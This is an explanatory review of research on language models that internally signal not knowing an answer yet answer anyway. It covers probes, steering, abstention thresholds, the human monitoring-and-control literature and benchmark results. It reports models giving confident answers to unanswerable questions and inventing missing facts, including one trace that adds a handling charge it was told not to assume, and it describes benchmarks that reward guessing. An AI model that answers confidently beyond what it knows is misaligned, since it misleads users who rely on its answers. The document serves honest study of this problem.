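# Internal signals of not knowing that language models fail to act on

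## What it means to detect not-knowing and to act on it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer almost any question, including ones that have no answer and ones about facts they never learned. Researchers who examine the numbers inside these models often find a signal that separates such questions from ordinary ones, yet the models frequently answer anyway. Researchers have not settled whether the problem lies in the signal or in how the model uses it, and there is evidence for both.

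In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on maths problems that lack information needed for the solution. One problem asks how much a shopper saves by buying an appliance through a television advertisement, but never mentions a handling charge. The prompt told the model to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information. The model's working still begins with three payments of $29.98 and a handling charge of $9.99, and it ends with a boxed answer, 6.

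A second failure, for comparison, comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models hold back from answering when they should. The question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, but gives neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its foot. The model writes more than once in its working that the length is missing. It then tries lengths of 5, 3√2 and 6 metres, considers working backwards from the multiple-choice options, and picks option B.

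Both models end with a definite answer, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell the cases apart. But the ladder model described the gap before answering, while the printed part of the appliance model's working does not mention one. It therefore helps to separate detection from decision. Detection means forming an internal signal that one does not know, or is likely to be wrong. Decision means using that signal to choose one of three actions: answering, abstaining (declining because the answer is unknown or does not exist, as opposed to refusing a harmful request), or asking a user, an expert or a tool for what is missing. Psychologists who study human memory drew this distinction first and call the two steps monitoring and control.

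Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, express the same idea in equations that can be fitted to data. A model forms a confidence in its answer, then compares it with a threshold to decide whether to abstain. In their equations, the probability of abstaining falls along an S-shaped curve as confidence rises. The threshold is the confidence level at which abstaining and answering are equally likely, and the steepness of the curve shows how strictly the model applies it. They offer the equations as a description of what the model computes and make no claim about how the network implements it.

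### Six kinds of not-knowing

"The model doesn't know" covers several situations, which differ in who could repair them.

Information may be missing from the question, as with the ladder. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) defines such a question as a problem that has lost a premise essential for determining a unique answer. The person asking can often supply the missing premise.

When a model has to answer from a given text alone, the text may lack the information it needs. Kirichenko and colleagues give an example in which a paragraph on events at the University of Chicago mentions January, May and the summer, and the question asks what the university holds every February. An answer may well exist, but the paragraph does not contain it.

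A model may not know a fact that some people know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model's knowledge boundary separates the facts it can recall from those it cannot. A search or a better-informed person can help with facts beyond that boundary.

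Nobody knows which country will host the 2050 Olympics, so there a search is no use.

A question can also rest on a false premise. Asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, the small open model OLMo 7B replied that he began in 1938 and finished in 1939. "I don't know" would also be a poor reply, because it wouldn't correct the premise that Orwell wrote the book.

Finally, a request can be formally impossible, meaning that the rules of maths or of a programming language alone show that it has no valid answer. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and a line of Python that raises an error because it treats the number 1 as text. Models returned 0 for the cotangent and True for the line of Python.

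These kinds overlap in some cases, but Du and Hu warn against pooling them because the tests for each rely on different ground truth. A fact unknown to this model differs most from the other five kinds, which concern answerability, meaning whether the given information, or anyone's knowledge, supports an answer. The birthday question does have an answer, so the uncertainty is about correctness, meaning whether this model's answer is right.

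### Reading and changing a hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. Any signal of not-knowing that exists before the model writes its answer must be in these numbers.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's hidden states without changing the model. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on 2,000 pairs of maths questions, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each pair.

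A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which a property increases. Researchers usually find one by taking the difference between the average hidden state for unanswerable prompts and the average for answerable prompts. Du and Hu first remove the variation that answerable prompts share, such as topic and format, which makes the remaining difference easier to read.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states while the model generates text, to test whether this changes the model's behaviour. The hidden state h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the addition. If a positive α raises abstention, a negative α lowers it, and random directions of the same size do neither, then the direction has some causal effect on whether the model abstains.

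AUROC, the usual measure of a signal, is the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes of Liu and colleagues scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on their main set of maths problems. AUROC depends only on the order of the signal's scores, so compressing them all into the range from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing their order would not affect it. A high AUROC therefore does not indicate where to set the threshold.

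A probe can find a signal that the model itself doesn't use. Researchers choose the labels and fit the probe's weights, but the model's later layers have their own weights and may not pick up the same combination of numbers. Du and Hu acknowledge this limit in their own work. When they write that a model "knows" a request is impossible, they mean only that a simple probe can recover the distinction from the hidden state. Steering is stronger evidence that a model uses a signal, but it shows only that behaviour responds to a push of a certain size. The signal's natural variation may be too small to matter. If a linear probe finds nothing, the information could still be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

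### When to answer, abstain or ask

To call a decision bad, one needs a standard for a good one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer is right with probability p can expect

p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

points from answering. This is above 0 exactly when p > c/(1 + c), so that fraction is the ideal threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the general rule to work by Chow in 1970. Kalai and colleagues run it backwards: pick a threshold t, tell the model what it is, and charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. (Their list of examples pairs t = 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 belongs to t = 2/3.)

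When c = 0, the threshold is 0, and guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Most tests of language models work this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. A model that developers have tuned to do well on such tests may use a threshold that suits the tests but is too low for its users.

Suppose c = 2, so the threshold is 2/3, and the model faces 100 questions. Its answer has a 0.9 chance of being right on 60 of them and a 0.2 chance on the other 40. Answering earns an average of 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points on each of the 60 and 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.4 points on each of the 40. A model that applies the threshold answers the 60 and abstains on the 40, for an expected score of 42 points, whereas a model that answers everything has an expected score of 42 − 56 = −14.

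Asking adds a third option. Say it costs k points, after which the model answers and is right with probability q. The expected score is (1 + c)q − c − k, which beats answering straight away when

p < q − k/(1 + c).

Asking must also score higher than abstaining, which requires q > (c + k)/(1 + c). With c = 2, k = 0.3 and q = 0.95, the model should ask whenever p is below 0.85. Asking about the 40 doubtful questions then adds 0.55 points each, or 22 in all, and raises the total from 42 to 64.

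This is a special case of a general rule about the value of information. *CATWAY* (2026), on robots that may ask for clarification, proves the rule for a single round of questions. Asking is best if and only if the answer reduces the expected loss from the decision by more than the penalty for asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly models human questioners using expected regret, the difference between how well one can expect to do by acting now and how well one could expect to do with no uncertainty. In the example, learning the right answer for certain would be worth 1 point on a doubtful question, where the alternative is to abstain for 0, but only 0.3 points on one of the surer questions.

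### Where the fault can lie

Two models can both answer all 100 questions for different reasons. One has no signal to tell the questions apart. The other has a perfect signal, the exact value of p for each question, but its threshold is 0.1. Both have an expected score of −14 points, and their answers can match word for word, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the fault is in the signal or the threshold.

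The difference between the two models appears only when somebody changes the threshold. Setting the second model's threshold to 2/3 raises its score to 42. The first model can use at most its average chance of being right, which is 0.62, so with a threshold of 2/3 it would abstain on everything and score 0. That is better than −14 and is the best a model without a signal can do.

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. Under a stated threshold of 0.75, all of them scored worse than a policy of never answering. But when forced to answer, they were right on only 35–61% of the questions, so, as Moon points out, the poor scores could reflect a lack of knowledge as well as bad decisions about whether to answer.

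At least five different faults can make a language model answer confidently when it shouldn't, or ask the user an unhelpful question.

A model may have no internal signal that it doesn't know an answer. In that case, its hidden states look similar whether it will get a question right or wrong, and probes trained to tell the two apart score near 0.5, which is chance. Encouraging such a model to abstain makes it abstain more, but just as often on questions it would have answered correctly as on those it would have gotten wrong.

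A model's internal signal may track the wrong property. The p in the formula is the chance that the question has an answer multiplied by the chance that the model gets it right if it does. A signal that tracks only the second factor could be 0.9 for a problem that is almost certainly missing a number. If the chance that the problem has an answer is 0.1, the true p is 0.09.

A model may have an internal signal that a question is impossible to answer but not use it when deciding whether to abstain. A probe can then separate answerable from impossible questions even though the model's behaviour does not reflect the difference. Du and Hu distinguish missing recognition, where the model never represents the impossibility, from failed routing, where it does but the information does not reach whatever produces abstention. If routing has failed, an external rule that overrides the model based on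 the probe's output could recover much of the lost score without giving the model new knowledge.

The threshold may be in the wrong place, including when the signal ranks questions well but runs too high. If the signal is 0.95 for the surer questions and 0.7 for the doubtful ones, its AUROC is unchanged, but with a threshold of 2/3 the model answers all of them. Moon tried to isolate the threshold step by showing models one of their own earlier answers, a stated probability that it was correct, and a threshold. The models then had to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.037. The test does not fully isolate the threshold, because some models also used their own estimate of the answer. The average rose to 0.18 when the models faced the same choice without a question.

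Frequent abstention also doesn't show that a model is applying a threshold. In the same study, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should increase it. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems.

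Lastly, the model may get help and use it badly. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which a reply has no value as information because it changes no belief, permission or later action; asking still carries a penalty. In the example, if the model misreads enough replies to lower q from 0.95 to 0.6, asking about the 40 doubtful questions loses 20 points, and abstaining would have been better. If it asks and then gives the answer it would have given anyway, the total drops to −26, 12 points worse than never asking.

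## How psychologists separate the two in people

Psychologists faced this problem in people long before anyone probed a language model. A student who leaves an exam question blank may have no answer in mind, may have the right answer but doubt it, or may trust her answer but fear the penalty for a mistake. Because the blank looks the same in each case, memory researchers measure confidence separately from the choice to answer. Some researchers now try to do the same with language models.

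### Information up, instructions down

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide the mental processes in a memory task into two levels. The object level does the learning and remembering, and the meta level holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, and control is the flow down, which starts, continues or stops activity at the object level. They compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives no information about the other end, so control needs monitoring to guide it, but they treat the two flows as logically independent.

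Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and another that acts on a system without any feedback. A language model with a readable signal of not knowing that never affected its answers would be an example of the first.

When people study, the flows form a loop. A student decides how well she needs to know an item, judges how well she knows it now, and keeps studying until she judges that she has reached her goal. More study changes how well she knows the item, which she then judges again. *Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) adds that students may drop a study strategy they find ineffective.

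People can also stop studying too early. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49%. Stopping is an act of control, but the error could be in monitoring. People may judge an item they have just studied by what is still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to whether they will remember it next week. Early unpublished results suggested that judgements made after a short delay are more accurate. If so, the decision about when to check one's memory affects how accurate the check is.

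Monitoring may not be a single ability. People can judge how hard an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know an answer they can't currently recall. These judgements do not correlate strongly with one another, so Nelson and Narens suspect that they reflect somewhat different aspects of memory.

Psychologists observe monitoring mostly by asking people to report on it. Nelson and Narens want psychologists to examine introspection for distortions, the way a specialist in optics examines a telescope, instead of trusting it as early astronomers trusted theirs. Even a distorted report matters, because the person may act on it.

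### Answering the same test twice

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, turned the framework into a quantitative experiment. In their model, a person asked a question retrieves their best candidate answer, estimates the probability that it is right, and volunteers it if that probability reaches a threshold.

How much a person remembers is separate from how well they can tell which memories are reliable. An eyewitness may remember very little of an event but know exactly which details to trust. If she reported only those details, her testimony would be short but entirely accurate. Another witness with the same memories but no sense of which ones are reliable would be no more accurate if allowed to say "I don't remember".

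For their first experiment, they gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a 60-question general-knowledge test. Some students wrote their own answers, and the others chose from five options. In the first phase, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the probability that each answer was right. They earned nothing for performance in this phase.

They then took the same test again with the option to skip questions. One group earned 1 shekel for each right answer and lost 1 for each wrong one, counting only a random sample of 15 questions. The other group also earned 1 shekel for each right answer but lost 10 for each wrong one, and every volunteered answer counted. Neither group earned or lost money for skipping. By the rule c/(1 + c), the ideal threshold is 0.5 for the mild penalty and about 0.91 for the harsh one.

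With the answer, the rating and the later choice for every question, Koriat and Goldsmith could take three measurements.

Monitoring is how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with gamma, a correlation based on every pair of one right and one wrong answer with different ratings. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong answer does. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If no ratings tied, gamma would equal 2 × AUROC − 1. Gamma averaged 0.87 for students who wrote their own answers and 0.68 for those who chose from options, where a guess has a one in five chance of being right. Someone who is right half the time and rates every answer at 50% is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings can't help decide which answers to withhold.

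Control sensitivity is how closely the choice to volunteer an answer follows the confidence rating. Gamma was even higher for this measure, at 0.97 for written answers and 0.93 for multiple choice. Ratings averaged 0.89 for volunteered answers and 0.29 for withheld ones. Students followed their confidence more closely than its accuracy justified, and Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that the students had no better guide.

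To estimate the threshold, they tried each rating a student had used as a possible cut-off and chose the one that best separated the volunteered answers from the withheld ones. The resulting thresholds accounted for 92% of all decisions and averaged 0.61 under the mild penalty and 0.84 under the harsh one. Because each estimate is an upper bound, students facing the harsh penalty were less cautious than the payoffs warranted, though they did appropriately require more confidence than under the mild penalty. The small models in Moon's tests hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated threshold rose.

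When students had to write an answer to every question, 46.7% of their answers were right. With the option to skip and a mild penalty, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right, but the share of all questions they answered correctly fell to 38.0%. Across both types of test, and after adjusting for an initial advantage in the group with the harsh penalty, the harsher penalty raised the accuracy of the answers given from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 44.6% to 39.1%. Only about 1% of answers changed between the phases, so almost all the improvement in accuracy came from leaving answers out.

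### When confidence misleads

These students monitored well and acted on it, so the first experiment could not show what happens when one step fails. For the second, Koriat and Goldsmith looked for questions that would impair monitoring. Many people are wrongly confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or that Mozart or Beethoven wrote the "Unfinished Symphony" (it was Schubert). Koriat and Goldsmith mixed 30 such deceptive questions with 30 standard ones and 30 very difficult ones, and gave all 90 to another 30 students under the mild penalty.

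| | Standard questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when students had to answer everything | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Average confidence | 31% | 32% |
| Monitoring: gamma between confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Control: gamma between confidence and volunteering | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated threshold | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Right answers among those volunteered | 75.0% | 21.0% |

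The students' monitoring broke down on the deceptive questions, but they still volunteered the answers they felt sure of, using about the same confidence threshold. Half of their volunteered answers had to be right for them to break even, and only about a fifth were.

The deceptive questions were also harder, which could have explained the poor result. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore built a comparison set from 12 standard and 18 difficult questions, on which students who had to answer everything were right 11.2% of the time. When students could skip questions, 63.0% of the answers they volunteered were right. This figure excludes three students who volunteered no answers. Students who knew little could therefore still be right on most of the answers they gave, as long as they could tell which answers they knew.

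The separation is imperfect. The link between confidence and volunteering was somewhat weaker for deceptive questions, perhaps because students' confidence in those answers shifted between the two phases. The order of the phases also mattered. Students who had to answer and rate every question before they could skip any used a threshold of 0.79 on deceptive questions, compared with 0.47 for students who could skip from the start. Rating their confidence may make people choosier about which answers they volunteer, so measuring monitoring may change control.

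Koriat and Goldsmith also cite other research in which monitoring was impaired. Misleading information after an event can leave witnesses confident that they saw three perpetrators when there were two. Young children, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome (a severe memory disorder) and patients with frontal lobe damage can all have relatively poor monitoring. People did not disregard accurate confidence in either of Koriat and Goldsmith's own experiments. Some researchers say language models do this, so the deceptive questions are a better parallel for a model that has no useful signal than for one that ignores its signal.

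### Keeping, withdrawing and asking for a hint

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts this design for language models. The battery has 524 questions in six sets, and Cacioli gave it to 20 models from the spring of 2026. Most questions have two options, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. The main measure is the share of wrong answers that a model withdraws minus the share of right answers that it withdraws. A model that keeps every answer or withdraws every answer scores 0.

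The comparison with people holds for the design of the test, because anything that produces answers can be made to answer every question and then offered the chance to take answers back, with both the answers and the retractions checked against a key. Cacioli does not claim that the mechanisms resemble human ones. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings of effort, ability and confidence collected from 12 models to predict failure, and likewise takes no position on whether models really monitor themselves. Saying that a model "monitors" can mean only that information about correctness reaches the process that makes the choice, without implying a feeling of doubt.

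The battery also leaves out part of the human experiment. In most of its sets, the model doesn't rate its confidence before choosing whether to keep or withdraw its answer, so confidence can't be compared with correctness or with withdrawal. The sample questions also don't state what keeping or withdrawing an answer earns, so the right threshold is undefined.

Cacioli later reanalysed the battery because of errors in related work. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) drops one set of 72 free-text questions, because the automatic grading had marked many right answers wrong, and keeps the 452 two-option questions. The table gives counts for eight of the models, calculated from the published rates. Its last column comes from a different test with different questions.

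| Model | Wrong answers kept | Right answers withdrawn | AUROC of stated confidence on another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 of 30 | 0 of 422 | 0.712 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 22 | 1 of 430 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 of 22 | 12 of 430 | 0.731 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 17 of 428 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 26 of 27 | 3 of 425 | 0.745 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 47 | 78 of 405 | 0.767 |
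| Gemma 3 12B | 29 of 65 | 112 of 387 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 6 | 422 of 446 | 0.769 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved most like the students. It withdrew 60% of its wrong answers and 19% (78) of its right ones, which raised its accuracy from 89.6% on all its answers to 94.5% on those it kept. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its answers, although almost all of them were right. The four Gemini models and Qwen3 80B Thinking kept nearly all of theirs.

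The 72 free-text questions also tested help-seeking. Before answering, a model could choose to answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each answered 98.6% of these questions directly. Because both withdrew wrong answers selectively elsewhere in the battery, Cacioli describes them as monitoring without regulating their behaviour in advance. But strong models may have been making the best choice by answering directly. A hint could earn at most half a point, so a model should answer directly whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5, and the questions were about as easy as giving the chemical formula for water. The faulty grading makes this explanation hard to check.

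### What keeping every answer can mean

Cacioli describes the models that keep nearly all their answers as "consistent with monitoring without control". That label is doubtful, because the behaviour also fits the paper's own definition of control without monitoring. The introduction defines that as a blanket policy that doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, which could equally describe keeping nearly every answer.

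Keeping every answer may reflect a missing signal or a very low threshold, as with the two models that answered all 100 questions. "Monitoring without control" describes only a third case, in which a signal is present but doesn't affect the choice. The keep-or-withdraw choices alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

The "blanket" label looks wrong, not just unproven, for two of the five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew three of its 452 answers, and all three were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew four, of which three were wrong. Because the models made so few errors overall, chance would very rarely produce this result. Both models seem to have some signal and to act on it only in extreme cases, which suggests a low threshold for keeping an answer. This would be easy to miss in the original analysis, which classed a model as blanket if it kept at least 95% of its answers.

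Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, withdrew 1 of its 24 wrong answers and 17 of its 428 right ones, about 4% of each, so its withdrawals were unrelated to correctness. But the evidence is thin. Cacioli calculates that a model must make at least 35 errors, and keep every one, before we can be reasonably certain that it keeps nearly all its errors. Half the models in the battery made fewer than 35. When Cacioli repeated the classification on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models were classified the same way at least 90% of the time.

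*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the source of the table's last column, provides better evidence that these models have a signal. In that study, 33 models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. All five models that had kept nearly everything gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones more often than chance, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. This shows that they have usable information about their own correctness on at least some questions, but it doesn't show that they had it for the questions they got wrong in the battery.

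A badly placed cut-off can also hide a useful signal in stated confidence. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of its MMLU answers. When Cacioli counted anything from 50 upwards as confident, 24 of the 33 models appeared confident in nearly all their errors. When the cut-off was raised to 90 or 95 for the same answers and ratings, confidence tracked correctness measurably in 28 or 29 of the 33. A model's response to a keep-or-withdraw question reflects only one cut-off, and the experimenter doesn't know where it is.

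A model that withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones on one test may not separate them on another. Gemma 3 12B withdrew 55% of its wrong answers and 29% of its right ones in the battery, but its stated confidence on MMLU separated right from wrong answers at almost exactly chance level. Across the 20 models that took both tests, how well a model separated right from wrong answers in the battery did not predict how well it did so in the atlas. The tests differed in their questions, wording and reply format, any of which could explain this.

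Some questions may also defeat monitoring in models, as the deceptive ones did in students. Cacioli reports that 17 of the 20 models got all six trick questions about invented words wrong, yet kept and bet on every answer. Six questions are very few, and these models gave no right answers to compare with the wrong ones. To find out whether such a model lacks a signal or fails to act on one, a researcher would need to measure its confidence on the same questions separately from its choice to keep the answers.

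## Questions whose answer is not in the passage

A model's hidden states can provide a measure of not-knowing that is separate from whether it answers. Reading comprehension is a convenient test of this because anyone can check whether a passage contains the answer to a question, whatever the model learned in training. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave the first clear demonstration that a model can answer a question even when its hidden states indicate that the passage doesn't contain the answer. They studied Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, three models trained to follow written instructions. All three are now several generations old, so the numbers are of historical interest.

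The questions came from three datasets. For SQuAD 2.0, people wrote questions that the paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. In one paragraph, Norman architecture comes between Anglo-Saxon and Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. Natural Questions contains real Google searches. To make unanswerable versions, Slobodkin and colleagues paired each search with the most similar paragraph from the same article that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. For example, a question about when the NBA added the three-point line comes with a paragraph about a soccer league that had one. Answering a MuSiQue question takes several facts in sequence, and in the unanswerable versions at least one is missing.

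### One added sentence

The plain prompt was an instruction to answer the question from the passage. A second prompt added a hint to reply "unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the passage (or, for MuSiQue, "N/A" if there was no correct answer). The hint contained no information about the question or the passage.

Slobodkin and colleagues scored only whether the model tried to answer. Their measure, F1, combines precision P, the share of abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, with recall R, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained:

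F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 without and with the hint. The second column is the score for abstaining on every question, calculated from the number of questions of each type.

| | Abstaining on everything | Flan-T5 | Flan-UL2 | OPT-IML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.7 | 37.3 → 91.5 | 46.3 → 92.3 | 43.9 → 85.4 |
| Natural Questions | 81.6 | 5.7 → 85.6 | 13.8 → 83.9 | 21.8 → 85.3 |
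| MuSiQue | 57.4 | 8.2 → 74.7 | 6.8 → 67.3 | 17.1 → 54.1 |

Flan-T5's rise in F1 from 5.7 to 85.6 with the hint is the most dramatic result in the paper, but F1 alone doesn't show whether the model abstained selectively. More than two-thirds of the Natural Questions items are unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 81.6. The published scores imply that Flan-T5 abstained on about 3% of the unanswerable questions without the hint and about 81% with it. With the hint, it also abstained on roughly 18% of the answerable questions, so its abstention was selective but far from perfect. On MuSiQue, OPT-IML scored lower with the hint than it would have by always abstaining.

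On answerable questions, the hint lowered a separate F1 score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the right one, by 8.3% on average. Flan-T5 dropped from 80.0 to 68.2 on Natural Questions but only from 94.3 to 92.3 on SQuAD 2.0.

One sentence in the prompt therefore changed the decision substantially without giving the model any new knowledge. The models may not have been deciding badly without it, though. The plain prompt resembles the first phase of Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, in which students had to answer every question, and the hinted prompt resembles the phase in which they could skip questions. Guessing in the first phase did not show that the students were overconfident, because they had been told to answer everything.

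The wording of the hint also mattered. In preliminary tests on SQuAD 2.0, Flan-T5 scored 89.4 on answers and abstentions combined when prompted to reply "unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the passage, but only 67.2 when prompted to reply "IDK" if it didn't know the answer.

### Abstentions among the less likely replies

Slobodkin and colleagues then looked for signs of not-knowing in probable replies that the models generated but did not return. Beam search, a common way of generating text, keeps the k most probable partial replies at each step and ends with k complete ones. Normally the program returns the most probable of these, but in this test it returned an abstention if any of the k replies contained one.

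As k grew, the models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions. Performance on answerable questions suffered less, falling by up to about 9 points of F1 at k = 7, so the models were not producing "unanswerable" as a lower-ranked reply to all questions alike. The size of the gain is uncertain. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0 with three replies, the paper reports that F1 rose from 50.1 to 65.4. Reaching 65.4 requires abstaining on nearly half of the unanswerable questions, but the paper's question-answering scores for the same setting imply only about 35%.

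### Reading answerability from the last layer

For the third test, Slobodkin and colleagues trained linear probes on 800 questions per dataset, half of them unanswerable. Each probe's input was the last layer's hidden state for the first token of the reply. With the plain prompt, the probes' F1 scores for spotting unanswerable questions were 82.8 to 90.4 on SQuAD 2.0, 85.5 to 87.3 on Natural Questions and 75.5 to 78.3 on MuSiQue.

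Adding the hint barely changed these scores. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the probe's F1 moved by 1.1 points or less, while the models' own behaviour moved by 37 to 80 points. The exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the probe's F1 rose from 75.5 to 84.9. This is the best evidence in the paper that the hint acted on the decision, because the signal should have become easier to read if the hint had made the models check the passage more carefully.

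The last layer determines the model's output, so a probe on it might only detect the word the model is about to produce. That can't explain the result for Flan-T5 on Natural Questions, because the model almost never abstained under the plain prompt.

The baseline is less convincing. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes with others trained on the model's initial embedding of the same token, which is the vector the model assigns to the token before taking any context into account. These baseline probes scored between 15 and 48. Because the initial embedding contains no information about the question or the passage, the comparison cannot show whether the main probes detect a missing answer or a quirk of wording that goes with unanswerable questions in some benchmarks. Tests on datasets the main probes had not been trained on address this better. The probes' scores fell but stayed well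 above the baseline.

Slobodkin and colleagues plotted the hidden states in three dimensions. The unanswerable questions that a model had answered lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined to answer. They interpret this position as a sign of uncertainty. It also suggests that the signal was weaker for the questions the model wrongly answered, in which case these errors were partly failures to detect that the passage didn't contain the answer.

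### Present in the model, or used by it

One of the two standard objections to conclusions drawn from probes is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested this by training probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then training the same kinds of probe on random labels. Each word in the vocabulary kept the same random label wherever it appeared. Language models contain no information about these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task tells us little about the language model. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity and recommend using probes with high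 selectivity.

This control works because the same words appear in training and testing. Whole questions rarely do, so memorising labels wouldn't help a probe for answerability, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of sentences. Researchers have to design a control for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written working will succeed. States from early in the working succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The real probes therefore had to beat control probes trained on labels that depend only on position.

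The other objection, that a model may not use what a probe can read, applies even to a perfect probe. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still read the property from the models' hidden states.

Concept erasure tests for use by removing a property from the hidden states and observing what changes. If v is a direction of length 1 that a probe relies on, then replacing each hidden state h with

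h − (h · v)v

leaves nothing along that direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this repeatedly. They trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and stopped when no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random directions.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Erasing this information left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at 94%. Erasing broad parts of speech, which a probe read with 92% accuracy, cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties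 they tried, how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT depended on it. They suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last one.

Slobodkin and colleagues erased answerability from Flan-UL2's last layer on SQuAD 2.0, using a newer method that calculates in one step the smallest change after which no linear classifier can recover the property. They made the change only for the first token of the reply and used the plain prompt. The model's F1 for abstention fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The published scores imply that it abstained on about 34% of the unanswerable questions before the change and about 18% after it. On answerable questions, F1 fell only from 94.1 to 91.8.

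Flan-UL2 seems to have used the signal when it abstained, since erasing an ignored signal should have changed nothing. This is evidence against the popular reading of the paper, that models detect that a question is unanswerable but ignore this signal. Together with the intermediate position of the questions the model wrongly answered, it makes it look more likely that the model abstains only when the signal is strong than that the signal has no effect on its output.

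However, this evidence covers only one model on one dataset, and there was no comparison with random directions like the one Elazar and colleagues made. The model's exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell by 5 points, so the erasure may have damaged more than answerability. A null result would have been inconclusive too. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) erased the label that its models had to predict, which was whether one sentence follows from another, and their accuracy hardly changed. According to the paper, hidden states hold many copies of the same information, and the method removed too little of it.

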